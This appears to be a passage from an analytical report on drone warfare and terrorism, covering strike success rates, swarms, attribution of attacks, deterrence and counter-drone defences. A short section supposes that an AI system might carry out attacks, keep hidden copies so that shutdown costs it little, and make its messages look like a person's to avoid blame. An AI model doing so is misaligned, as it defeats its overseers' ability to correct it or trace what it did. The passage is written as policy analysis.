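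Brovdi put the average cost at $1,050 per casualty. This is within the range that Aguirre's cost formula gave for a death, but Brovdi's figure includes the wounded, so each death cost more. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his other numbers. At $1,050 each, 50,289 casualties cost about $53 million, or only $120 per strike mission, a quarter of what Jajcay's flights cost. Brovdi may have left out missions against equipment, or reusable drones may have flown many of them.

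Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, reports that the Vampire bomber drone was the most effective strike system of 2025 in Ukraine's official scoring. The Vampire costs $20,000 and is reusable, so its success is weak evidence about how well expendable drones work.

UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) gives the defence ministry's monthly totals for the armed forces as a whole. Verified drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, and the yearly total passed two million in November. The ministry says these attacks killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers, about one for every six hits. Many of the hits were on vehicles, radars and supply stores.

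Ukrainian units film each hit, and specialists at a government defence agency check the video. According to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), verified hits earn a unit points that it can exchange for more drones and other equipment. The video makes it difficult to invent a hit, but the points give units a reason to claim every hit they can. Video of a successful strike also doesn't show how many drones failed before it, or whether a mortar had already wounded the soldier.

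The totals may have grown mainly because Ukraine flies more drones. *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%* quotes the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that drones flew 304,000 missions of all kinds and hit about 81,500 targets in one November, apparently that of 2025. That is 27 hits per hundred missions. A year later, Brovdi's forces made 26 hits per hundred, also counting reconnaissance flights. The comparison is rough, because Syrskyi's figures cover the whole military and Brovdi's only one branch, but it does not suggest that the average flight had become much more successful.

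### The share of casualties

Jajcay thought it broadly accurate to say that drones of all types caused 60 to 70 percent of casualties in the war. Molloy puts their share at about 80 percent. According to Ukrainian General Staff figures published by the Kyiv Independent, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September 2026, or about 70 percent. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge that Ukraine has achieved a drone* (2026) gives 96 percent for March 2026.

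The last two figures don't fit together well. Ukrainian drones caused almost 34,000 casualties in March, close to the September number. If both percentages are right, all other weapons combined caused about 1,400 casualties in March and 13,500 in September. A nearly tenfold increase is hard to believe, so the two totals are probably not comparable.

The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who said that Russian first-person-view drones attacking along roads caused 70 percent of the injuries treated at a medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025. Hospital staff are not rewarded for attributing injuries to drones, but the figure covers only one unnamed facility, in a sector where Russian drones were especially active.

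The exact share is uncertain, but these sources agree that drones cause most of the casualties. They do so despite often failing, because both armies can replace them by the million. Drones haven't won the war for either side. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, a 2025 article from the Royal United Services Institute in London, pointed out that Ukraine was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground, although it led the world in using drones. This would be less discouraging to a terrorist who only wants to kill people than to a general trying to win a war.

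Russian drone pilots have attacked so many civilians in southern Ukraine that people call the practice a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War notes that a United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. These pilots kill people they can see on camera, whereas Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to weaken the aversion to killing partly by sparing attackers the sight of their victims. The attacks probably come closest to the crime that the last-mile argument describes, although the pilots have the support of an army.

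### What terminal guidance changes

A pilot can lose contact with a drone just before it hits, because hills and buildings block the radio signal near the ground and vehicles often carry jammers. Terminal guidance steers the drone through this last stretch. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) describes a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres.

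*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the best-known estimate of the software's effect. It reports that success rates rose from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Soldiers could learn to use the software in 30 minutes to a day, while the basic pilot course that Jajcay describes takes about five weeks.

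These rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. They also include strikes within a "reasonable radius" of the target, whereas Jajcay counted only hits on it. The improvement depends heavily on the starting point, and 70 to 80 percent is less than double the 43 percent of flights that succeeded for Jajcay's team.

His breakdown of failures allows a rough estimate. If software had saved every drone his team lost to jamming and interference, and those drones had then done as well as the others, the team's success rate would have been 68 percent, the same as in the peaceful city. To reach the CSIS range, the software would also have to prevent some of the pilots' own misses. It could plausibly do so because it takes over the hardest part of the flight, but it can't fix a dead battery or a charge that doesn't explode.

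In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry tested drones from seven companies against a moving vehicle. The pilots took their hands off the controls at the end of each attempt. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each company had three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits 80 percent of the time would pass about 90 percent of the time, and one that hits half the time would pass half the time. The result is consistent with the CSIS estimate, but three attempts are too few to confirm it. The published scenario did not include jamming.

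Accounts from the battlefield differ. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, replied to Jajcay in 2026 that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem he described. But Small Wars Journal found in May 2026 that first-person-view quadcopters still had reliability problems because of cold, fog, ice, dust, jamming and ill-matched parts. Both could be right about different drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million it built that year. The ministry says that hits with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but the September figure may still be small if the January one was.

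Syrskyi's and Brovdi's totals show no jump in hits per hundred missions, though there should have been one if most drones had gone from a 15 percent success rate to 75 percent. Either most drones still lacked the software, or it helped less than the interviews suggested, or Russian defences improved enough to cancel much of the gain.

### Who chooses the targets

At the end of 2026, people still chose most targets in Ukraine and often flew the drones as well. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles and drones and no infantry, but CSIS notes that people operated all of the machines remotely.

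Software has started to reduce the number of pilots needed. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for a group of drones. A battalion that used it to carry supplies doubled its deliveries within a month. The operator still takes manual control of each drone for the final minutes. If ten drones arrived together, nine would have to wait for the operator, so a small group with few pilots would still be limited at the end of the flight.

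Russia may be further along with weapons that find their own targets. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says that Russia uses AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that their automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). His remarks don't establish how often these drones attack something that no person selected. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone with terminal guidance, the Tyuvik, which makes the final attack by itself after an operator picks the target.

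Evidence of swarms in combat is limited to small groups. Veselov (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, a post on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people often use it for large raids by drones that don't coordinate. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* lists some better candidates. Israel used what the article calls the first combat swarm in Gaza in 2021, although it is unclear how those drones communicated. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator, and has since tested up to 25 drones together. Russia's V2U drones recognise each other by wing colour, and if one misses its target, the next can take over. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can lead those behind it astray, so coordination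 can also cause many drones to fail at once.

Swarmer's chief executive told AFP that Ukrainian forces had used the company's technology in combat since April 2024, with people choosing the targets. The same report, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (blue News, 2026), quotes the head of the defence ministry's AI centre as saying that swarms are still "in the test phase". The head of The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, calls swarms "completely overrated".

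The largest claim appears in *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency TASS. It quotes a defence ministry journal on autonomous groups of 20 to 30 long-range drones in February 2026, but offers no evidence that anyone outside Russia could check. Even if the claim is true, 30 drones are far too few for the mass attack that Russell fears.

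### When nine out of ten fail

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian industry are a harder test of whether sending many drones can make up for their fragility. The Royal United Services Institute found that only about 10 of every 100 to 150 drones sent at a defended site reach it, and that those often do negligible damage, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Yet *Precise mass in action*, Plichta's peer-reviewed study of the attacks between June 2022 and January 2025, concluded that they severely harmed Russia despite its air defences.

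Both could be right because the campaign is so large. Molloy counts approximately 30,000 long-range flights in 2025. If only 7 percent arrived, that would still be 2,100 drones. Between January and May 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 refineries, and nearly 40 percent of Russia's primary refining capacity was out of action. No terrorist group could launch 30,000 long-range drones in a year, so a 7 percent success rate would be a real limit for a small attacker.

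Success rates also change. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (2026) reports that one of Ukraine's main long-range drones at first caught Russian air defences by surprise, but its success rate then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery. An army that attacks every night gives its enemy time to improve its defences, whereas someone who attacks only once might benefit from the surprise and never face those improvements.

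### Spiderweb and the drones inside Iran

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called "Spiderweb", Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks inside Russia. One of the bases was in Irkutsk, 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that pilots in Ukraine launched the drones simultaneously. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many pilots, and took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning.

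Ukraine claimed that the attack did $7 billion worth of damage and hit 41 aircraft, roughly one for every three of the 117 drones used. US officials told Reuters that it hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, which is at most one hit for every six drones and about one aircraft destroyed for every twelve. Even on the lowest count, the attack was cheap for the damage it did. If each drone cost $2,000, four times the price of a front-line drone, all 117 would have cost $234,000, far less than a single bomber.

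Homeland Security Newswire's *Moving Targets*, an article on drone terrorism, argues that any actor could carry out a similar operation, because the capability relies on ordinary commercial hardware and software. The argument is persuasive about the machines but much less so about the rest of the operation. An intelligence service had to move the drones across a hostile border and keep the plan secret for a year and a half. Its pilots worked from Ukraine, where the Russian police couldn't arrest them. In a terrorist cell with 117 pilots, any one of them might talk or get caught. A smaller group could avoid most of these difficulties by attacking a single place close to home with a few drones, but it couldn't expect results on the same scale.

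Less is known about what Israel's drones achieved inside Iran twelve days later. Israeli officials said that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had set up a drone base near Tehran and used it to attack missile launchers on 13 June. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Mossad had spent months smuggling in parts for hundreds of explosive quadcopters. ProPublica later reported that about 70 commandos inside Iran had attacked air defences and missile launchers, and the Associated Press traced the preparations back several years.

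Some 200 Israeli aircraft attacked Iran that same morning, which makes it hard to tell which damage the drones caused and which the aircraft caused. The drones were there partly to clear the way for the aircraft, so the operation is weak evidence of what drones could achieve by themselves.

In both cases, small machines damaged far more expensive equipment deep inside a country with strong defences. But the attackers had spent well over a year preparing, with secret services and trained people that no small group has. Spiderweb is good evidence that fragile drones can destroy valuable targets in the open, but neither operation is evidence that a few people could organise such an attack.

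### Armed groups and cartels

The Islamic State flew explosive drones in Iraq in the 2010s. According to an article in Homeland Security Newswire, they caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and American jamming stopped most of them. Two attempts to assassinate national leaders with drones failed, one against Maduro in 2018 and one against Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in 2021.

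Since then, attacks have become much more common in some places. In Mexico, where Kempkey and colleagues found 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, there were 107 in 2021 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Most of this growth came before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine, so the training can't explain it. Many of these attacks may have hurt nobody. In the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, local surgeons write in *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* that widespread use of armed drones has already begun. Roadside bombs mostly injure the legs and pelvis, while drones cause more wounds to the head, neck and arms.

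A few drone attacks have killed many people. In October 2023, drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, and nobody claimed the attack. An Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, and a Hezbollah drone killed four Israeli soldiers at a training base that October. In December 2025, drone strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, Sudan, killed 114 people, including 63 children, according to the World Health Organization. Local officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary army that controls much of western Sudan.

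None of these attacks comes close to the most alarming forecasts. Russell thought attacks with a few dozen home-made drones might become about ten times as deadly as a truck bomb, which he estimated would mean 500 to 1,000 deaths. The toll in Homs was within his range for an ordinary truck bomb. His warning about an attack with roughly 100,000 autonomous weapons remains untested because no armed group is known to have nearly that many.

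The sceptics were right that large coordinated attacks would be hard for armed groups, but their argument that older methods could do the same job has held up less well. Drones reached people at the academy in Homs and the base in Jordan, where a truck bomber would have had trouble getting in. The sceptics' hope that states would keep such weapons from armed groups looks weaker still. Hezbollah and the militia that attacked the base in Jordan had Iran's backing, and the Rapid Support Forces are closer to an army than to a terrorist cell. This fits Aguirre's view that the main danger from armed groups arises when a government supplies them.

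### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Armies could answer much of the question about performance by publishing, for a sample of units, how many drones they received, how many took off and what happened to each one. Even better, they could give terminal guidance software to a randomly chosen half of the teams in one sector and compare the results. Ukraine already checks its hits on video, so it would mainly have to record the misses as carefully. If teams with the software needed only one or two drones per target through a winter of jamming and fog, the drones' fragility would matter much less for a small attacker.

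Researchers need a count of drone attacks by armed groups that includes the failures and records the number of drones, the number of people involved, the casualties and any state sponsor for each attack. The most worrying case would be one in which a few people without a sponsor used drones to kill dozens at a well-guarded place, especially if others then repeated it. If cheap terminal guidance had been on sale for several years and groups without sponsors were still killing very few people per attack, that would be good evidence that the difficulty lies in organising an attack rather than in the machines.

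The mass attack that Russell fears would need a different test, because trials of steered drones can't show whether thousands of autonomous weapons would work together. Governments could test large groups against dummies on a closed range, with independent observers, and publish only the overall success rate. Comparing that rate for groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand machines would be most informative. If it stayed the same, a larger attack would mostly require buying more machines, but if it fell sharply as groups grew, Aguirre's cost per death would rise as the attacker added machines.

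## Whether the sender of a drone attack can be identified

Investigators may learn who made the drone used in an attack, and even who launched it, without learning who ordered the attack.

On 4 August 2018, drones exploded near a parade in Caracas where Nicolás Maduro was speaking. Investigators soon knew that the drones were M600s, large commercial models made by the Chinese company DJI, but this hardly helped identify the sender because DJI sells drones all over the world. The police arrested six people within a day and Juan Requesens, an opposition member of parliament, on 7 August. Who ordered the attack is still in dispute, and some people doubt that anyone was trying to kill Maduro. He blamed Colombia's president the same evening, and Colombia denied it. Requesens spent two years in detention, where his jailers allegedly tortured him to get a confession, which would make any confession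 poor evidence.

Investigators of cyberattacks have the same trouble. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and warn that answering one question doesn't necessarily answer another. One of their cases is NotPetya, a self-spreading program that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, partly because the attackers had reused code from earlier Russian operations. But Malik and colleagues found no public record of who authorised a program that could spread beyond Ukraine.

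With an autonomous weapon, the person who gave the order may not have chosen the victim, which makes it harder to hold him responsible. Malik and colleagues cite an appeal judgment from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a commander isn't guilty merely because he knew of some risk of crimes. If a machine acts in seconds, he may have no warning before it does harm. The International Criminal Court's rules on commanders are broader, so a prosecution there might succeed. Still, a court could acquit the person who activated a weapon even if investigators know who he is.

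### What wreckage can show

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, Kallenborn said he thought a large attack would help investigators, because many drones would end up on the ground, where specialists could examine how they worked and where they came from. Russell answered that a mortar bomb made in Vietnam doesn't show that the Vietnamese fired it.

Kallenborn described what investigators can learn about a drone from its wreckage, and Russell described how little that may reveal about its user, so both are right. They disagree only if the wreckage also contains clues to who launched it.

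Suppose each wreck has a 5 percent chance of containing such a clue, independently of the others. Investigators would then have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one clue in nine wrecks, the number the man in Lisbon might leave around a window in Oslo, and a more than 99 percent chance in a hundred. Independence is doubtful here too, because a hundred drones from one production run have the same parts and software, so investigators who have examined one may learn little from the rest. Kallenborn's argument works better for clues that vary from drone to drone, such as traces from the people who handled them.

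Kallenborn said that investigators have to look beyond the drone. The sender of an autonomous drone can be gone before it reaches its target, so Kallenborn wanted the police to watch the areas around likely targets and the intelligence services to watch groups that might attack.

He also gave an example that favours Russell. He had seen reports, which he wasn't sure were true, that Turkish personnel flew some of Azerbaijan's drones in its war with Armenia. A Turkish part in the wreck of one of these drones would show investigators that Turkey had supplied it, but not whether a Turkish or an Azerbaijani soldier had flown it.

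### Five investigations

The table compares five cases by what investigators had to work with and how soon a government publicly accused somebody.

| Case | Physical evidence | First official accusation | Still open or in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas, August 2018 | Remains of commercial drones | Same day | Who ordered it, and why |
| Abqaiq, September 2019 | Remains of drones and missiles | Same day | Who in Iran ordered it |
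| Baghdad, November 2021 | Remains of small drones | Nobody named in the first findings, after three weeks | Who launched it and who ordered it |
| Leipzig, August 2026 | An unexploded drone and a control antenna | 28 days | Who in Russia ordered it |
| Lakenheath, November 2026 | No drone recovered | None after two weeks | Everything, including who made the drones |

Accusations made soon after an attack tend to be less reliable. Maduro blamed Colombia before anyone could have examined the drones properly. The United States blamed Iran on the day of the attack on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, although the Houthis had claimed responsibility.

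In the Saudi case, later evidence supported the accusation. Four days after the attack, Saudi officials showed reporters the remains of drones and cruise missiles that they said were Iranian. Britain, France and Germany also blamed Iran after nine days. In January 2020, UN experts concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons probably couldn't have flown that far from Yemen. It therefore took days to identify the likely maker and almost four months to rule out the group that had claimed responsibility. Iran denies involvement, and there is no public proof of who gave the order.

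After drones attacked the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, a government committee traced their launch to an area north-east of the city but named no suspects. Unnamed security officials and militia members told reporters that an Iran-backed militia had carried out the attack with Iranian-made equipment. If they were right, investigators would still have to find out whether anyone in Iran's government had approved it.

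Iran might not be legally responsible for an attack even if its help is proved. Malik and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for what its own armed forces do, but that the International Court of Justice set a much stricter test for groups outside the state. Under that test, a government can fund, organise and equip a group, and help choose its targets, without becoming responsible for what the group does. The accuser has to show that the government had effective control of the operation itself. A state that gives drones to a militia therefore has some legal protection even after investigators trace the drones back to it.

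The Leipzig investigation went furthest in identifying the sender. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives struck a Ukrainian transport aircraft at Leipzig/Halle Airport but did not explode. Bluewin's *Drone Carrying Explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport* reports that US officials soon told the *Wall Street Journal* the drone probably belonged to the Russian government, while Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, referred only to "foreign powers". On 1 September Dobrindt publicly blamed Russia, citing police investigations, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings, according to Höller (2026) in *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*.

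The best public evidence about who launched the drone came from equipment other than the drone itself. According to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence*, which draws on investigative files obtained by the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, investigators found DNA on an antenna used to control the drones and matched it to a Belarusian man through police records in Finland and Lithuania. The investigators suspect that a Russian, whom they believe to be a GRU officer, prepared the operation.

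This supports Kallenborn's advice to look beyond the drone. It also shows that fragile machines can expose the people who use them. Investigators think that the attackers had three drones, that two were destroyed on take-off, and that the third left its explosives on the airfield, where police could examine them. Somebody also had to be close enough to launch the drones. An attacker with more reliable, longer-range drones might have left less evidence in Germany.

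No court has tested any of this. The suspected organiser is thought to be in Russia, and the Belarusian is still at large. Vladimir Putin accused Germany of falsifying the evidence. The American officials may have known the answer weeks before Germany announced it, but an intelligence service often can't publish what it knows without revealing how it found out. Such delays can last years; Bluewin notes that the Czech government blamed the GRU in 2021 for explosions at an ammunition depot in 2014.

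### Flights that left nothing behind

On the evening of 13 November 2026, American personnel at RAF Lakenheath, an airbase in eastern England, took shelter after an alarm. The US Air Force said it had responded to "suspected unauthorized drone activity" and that nothing was damaged, according to Vanguard's *US says forces responded to suspected drone activity over base in Britain* (2026). Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that about six drones had flown around the base and that American counter-drone equipment had repelled them. Cyprus Mail's *US military repelled drones at UK airbase this month, FT reports* (2026) adds that nobody recovered a drone and that the *Financial Times*'s unnamed sources suspected Iran.

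Investigators therefore had none of the wreckage Kallenborn describes. Without a drone to examine, the authorities can't rule out that some carried weapons or spying equipment, according to UNN's *US forces repelled drones at a British air base* (2026). They may not know whether they stopped an attack or a surveillance flight. The defence protected the base, but bringing drones down inside the fence would have given investigators physical evidence to start from.

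There may not have been any drones. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Американски войници в Англия се евакуираха в укрития заради дронове* (2026) cites the website Dronewatch Europe, which pointed out that nobody had published proof of them and that observers may have misidentified objects during earlier alarms at the base. The later *Financial Times* report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't supply proof either. In November 2024, the US Air Force reported drones near Lakenheath and two neighbouring bases over several days. About 60 British military personnel helped to investigate, but nobody claimed the flights and their origin is still unknown.

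In September 2026 a farmer saw a group of men with white vans at RAF Fairford, another British base used by American aircraft, and told the police. Within seven weeks, British police had charged two men and the US Justice Department had charged three more, whom it called Iranian operatives. Tehran denies involvement, and these charges are also unproven. But the men near Fairford could be seen, arrested and questioned, while whoever flew the drones at Lakenheath may never have come near the fence. The last-mile argument would predict this difference, although this is only one pair of cases and the men at Fairford were allegedly planning an attack.

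Britain has many more unexplained sightings. Kyiv Independent's *UK military sites see near-daily drone incidents in 2026* (2026) reports 126 drone incidents at or near British defence sites in 2024, 250 in 2025 and about 340 in the first eight months of 2026, based on figures the *Independent* obtained under freedom-of-information law. The monthly average roughly doubled each year, from about 10 in 2024 to 21 in 2025 and 42 in 2026.

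A sighting is not an attack. Some sightings are mistakes, and others may be hobbyists who flew too close. Reports also rise when people look harder. In the week of the Lakenheath alarm, the base had asked local residents to report suspicious drones. However, mistakes alone would have to be very common to explain the whole increase. If half of the 340 reports in 2026 were wrong, the remaining 170 would still outnumber all the reports from 2024.

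The British government has not said whom it suspects. Experts quoted by the *Independent* pointed to people working for Russia or Iran, but their suspicion is much weaker evidence than DNA on an antenna. The Citizen's *Explosive drone found near Ukrainian plane at German airport* reports that German authorities suspect Russia of organising many of the drone flights over airports, bases and factories, either to spy or to confuse and intimidate people. A drone sent to intimidate doesn't need to hit anything, so it can fly home and leave no wreck.

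Drone operators have therefore stayed anonymous most often when their flights hurt nobody. A drone that explodes leaves parts behind, and governments will put far more effort into finding a bomber than into finding someone whose drone did no harm.

### How large the penalty must be

Kallenborn wanted governments to punish drone attacks, or at least to name and shame those responsible. He compared this with the military strikes on Syria after its government used sarin. He doubted that such responses would matter between major powers already at war, but thought they could work in smaller cases.

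Whether punishment can deter an attack depends on how likely the sender thinks it is. A sender who weighs costs and benefits will hold back if

probability of attribution × penalty > gain

Suppose an attack is worth $1 million to the sender. To deter him, the penalty must exceed $2 million if he expects a 50 percent chance that investigators will identify him, and $10 million if he expects a 10 percent chance.

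Governments often can't raise a penalty that far. Dylan Earl, who recruited the men who burned the London warehouse, got 17 years in prison, and five times that would be 85. States are hard to punish more severely partly because they can retaliate. After Leipzig, Germany said it would close Russia's consulate general in Bonn and end the leases of the Russian cultural centre in Berlin. UNN's *In Germany, one of the suspects in the sabotage at Leipzig Airport* reports that Germany was also expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats and family members. Russia responded by closing the German consulate general in St Petersburg and Germany's cultural institutes across Russia, so the punishment also hurt Germany. Germany can't close the same consulate again after another attack. A penalty five times as severe might start a larger conflict, and the chair of NATO's military committee said in September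 that the alliance had to balance deterrence against escalation.

The penalty also has to reach the right person. If the police catch only a hired recruit, the officer behind the attack may face little more than being unable to travel to Germany, even if his government suffers.

Wrong accusations also weaken deterrence. Soon after the Leipzig attack, before Germany had published any evidence, Ukraine's ambassador asked, "Who else could it be but Russia?" Suppose a government expects a 50 percent chance of punishment if it attacks and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't, because others will blame it for somebody else's drones. Attacking then raises its risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points. If the attack is worth $1 million to that government, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter it, compared with $2 million if the government were never punished for attacks it didn't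 carry out. Governments that blame Russia for every light over an airfield may therefore make it less reluctant to attack.

Putin has used this uncertainty. WTOP News' *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the agency had tracked around 200 incidents across Europe that Western officials blamed on Russia. In May, Putin challenged the agency to "name one proven fact". A denial like this can succeed without persuading investigators if allies disagree about the evidence and so can't agree on a penalty.

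A long campaign is riskier for the sender than a single attack. If investigators have an independent 10 percent chance of identifying the sender after each attack, they have a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attacks. Identifying the sender once may also help them with older cases. The man whose DNA was on the Leipzig antenna is also a suspect in a 2024 fire at a Polish hardware store.

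For a group that wants the credit, as the Houthis did after Abqaiq, an accusation may even be part of the gain.

### What could punish an AI system

An AI system can't be imprisoned, but its operators could switch it off, retrain it, or take away its computers and money. These penalties would deter it only if it wanted to avoid them. A system that cared only about killing one person might not mind being switched off afterwards. If it didn't mind any of these losses, the penalty in the formula would be zero, and even certain identification would not deter it.

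To deter the system, the penalty must also be something it could avoid by behaving well. If it expected its developers to replace it next month anyway, it would lose only a month by being switched off today. Believing it had little time left could even make an attack more attractive to it. If it had hidden copies elsewhere, it might lose almost nothing by being switched off.

Governments could instead punish the people responsible for the system. Malik and colleagues note that a machine can't form criminal intent, and for military systems they base a state's responsibility on its decision to deploy the machine. A similar rule for companies would give developers a reason to test and supervise their systems more carefully. The rule would not deter the system itself unless the system cared what happened to its developer.

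Investigators would also have to find out whether a person had told the AI system to attack. The owner might blame the system for an attack he had ordered, or a system acting alone might make its messages look like a person's. Parts from the drone would probably not show which had happened. Investigators would need records of what the system did and what its users asked it to do, and the system or its owner might control the computers that held those records.

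Identifying the sender would be useful even if no threat could deter an AI system, because people who knew which system was responsible could try to stop it before it attacked again. But identifying such a system could help prevent only later attacks, whereas the fear of arrest may prevent a human criminal's first one.

### How to find out whether anonymity lasts

Governments could publish a record of suspected drone flights over protected sites. For each flight, the record would show whether anyone confirmed that a drone was there, whether anyone recovered it, and how far investigators had got after two years in identifying who made it, who launched it and who gave the order. It should list harmless flights separately from attacks, because a low success rate in tracing sightings is little evidence of how often investigators can trace bombings. Electronic identification, which makes a drone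 broadcast a registered identity, could help exclude hobbyists from the count.

A trial of the Leipzig suspects would show how much of the case holds up when defence lawyers can challenge it. But Germany would have to catch them first, and it may never reach the one in Russia. Courts may test the Fairford cases sooner, or at least the claim that men arrested in England were working for Iran.

Governments could also run blind tests with unarmed drones. One team would plan a flight on a closed range, and independent investigators would try to identify the team from the wreckage and ordinary records. Repeating the tests every year and publishing only the overall success rate would show whether investigators were keeping up as drones became more autonomous.

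The last-mile argument would be much more convincing if several deadly attacks in countries at peace remained unsolved for years, even though investigators had recovered the drones and governments had cooperated. The 2023 attack in Homs, which nobody claimed, is weaker evidence because Syria was in a civil war and outsiders could hardly investigate it properly. If investigators kept identifying the people behind attacks within a few months, while flights like those at Lakenheath stayed unexplained, senders could count on anonymity for spying and intimidation but much less for killing.

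## Whether defences can stop drones that come in large numbers

An attacker who stays unknown still gains little if the defenders stop every drone. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for CNAS, explains that defenders have to detect the drone, identify it, decide what to do, stop it, and check whether that worked, usually within minutes. A failure at any step can let the drone through. If each of the first four steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, all four succeed only 81 percent of the time.

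### Detecting and identifying a drone

*Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, lists radar as the sensor with the longest range, about six miles for a small drone. Radar detects objects by the radio waves they reflect, and an operator can mistake a small drone for a bird or a swaying tree. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot from about 2.5 miles away, but they can't detect a drone that has no such link. Ordinary cameras work up to about two miles in good light, and heat-sensing cameras up to about 1.3 miles. Fog, rain and buildings reduce both distances.

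Microphones are cheap, and Ukraine has attached many of them to mobile phone towers to track Shaheds by the sound of their engines. The microphones work less well in noisy places such as cities.

These ranges leave defenders little time. A drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers six miles in six minutes and 1.3 miles in 78 seconds. At 300 miles an hour, it would cover the six miles in 72 seconds.

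Defenders can detect a drone and still fail to recognise it as a threat. In January 2024, a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. US forces had detected the drone long before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash", according to The Washington Times (2025).

Such mistakes are hard to avoid where attacks are rare. If a base's sensors raise ten false alarms a day and a real attack comes once a year, the operators get 3,650 false alarms for each real one and may stop taking alarms seriously. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but might also make them miss a real drone.

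Defenders who have identified a hostile drone must choose a weapon, and in peacetime they also need the legal power to use it. A missile that is acceptable over the sea could kill people on the ground if fired over a town. Pettyjohn and Campbell want software to speed up these decisions, especially against large attacks. If the software also selects targets and fires without waiting for a person to approve, the defence is an autonomous weapon, like the Phalanx gun, and might shoot down a harmless aircraft.

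### Jamming, guns and interceptor drones

A jammer drowns out the radio link between the drone and its pilot or sends the drone false signals. The drone then usually hovers, flies home or flies to another preset point. Jamming uses only electricity, and a fixed jammer has a range of one or two miles. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the flights that Jajcay counted.

CBO warns that jamming radio links has no effect on drones that don't need them, such as those that steer themselves or are controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

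Guns can stop a drone whether or not it has a radio link to an operator. Their ammunition costs far less than a guided missile, but small drones are hard to hit, and bullets that miss can do harm where they land. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that Ukraine is adding modern anti-aircraft guns to its defences against jet-powered drones. Ukraine's published totals count drones stopped by guns together with those stopped by aircraft, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones, so they don't show how well guns work by themselves.

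An interceptor drone rams the attacking drone or explodes next to it. Ukrainian models cost a few thousand dollars each. UA.News reports that Ukraine is testing new models and that some have already shot down dozens of jet-powered drones. But Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). An interceptor that destroys itself can stop only one drone, so the defender needs at least as many interceptors as attackers, plus spares for misses.

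### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats a drone until part of it burns or breaks. The British Ministry of Defence says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. In November 2025 it said that the laser had shot down drones capable of 650 kilometres an hour in a trial. CBO expects lasers to be expensive to buy, and warns that a beam that misses could blind somebody or damage a satellite.

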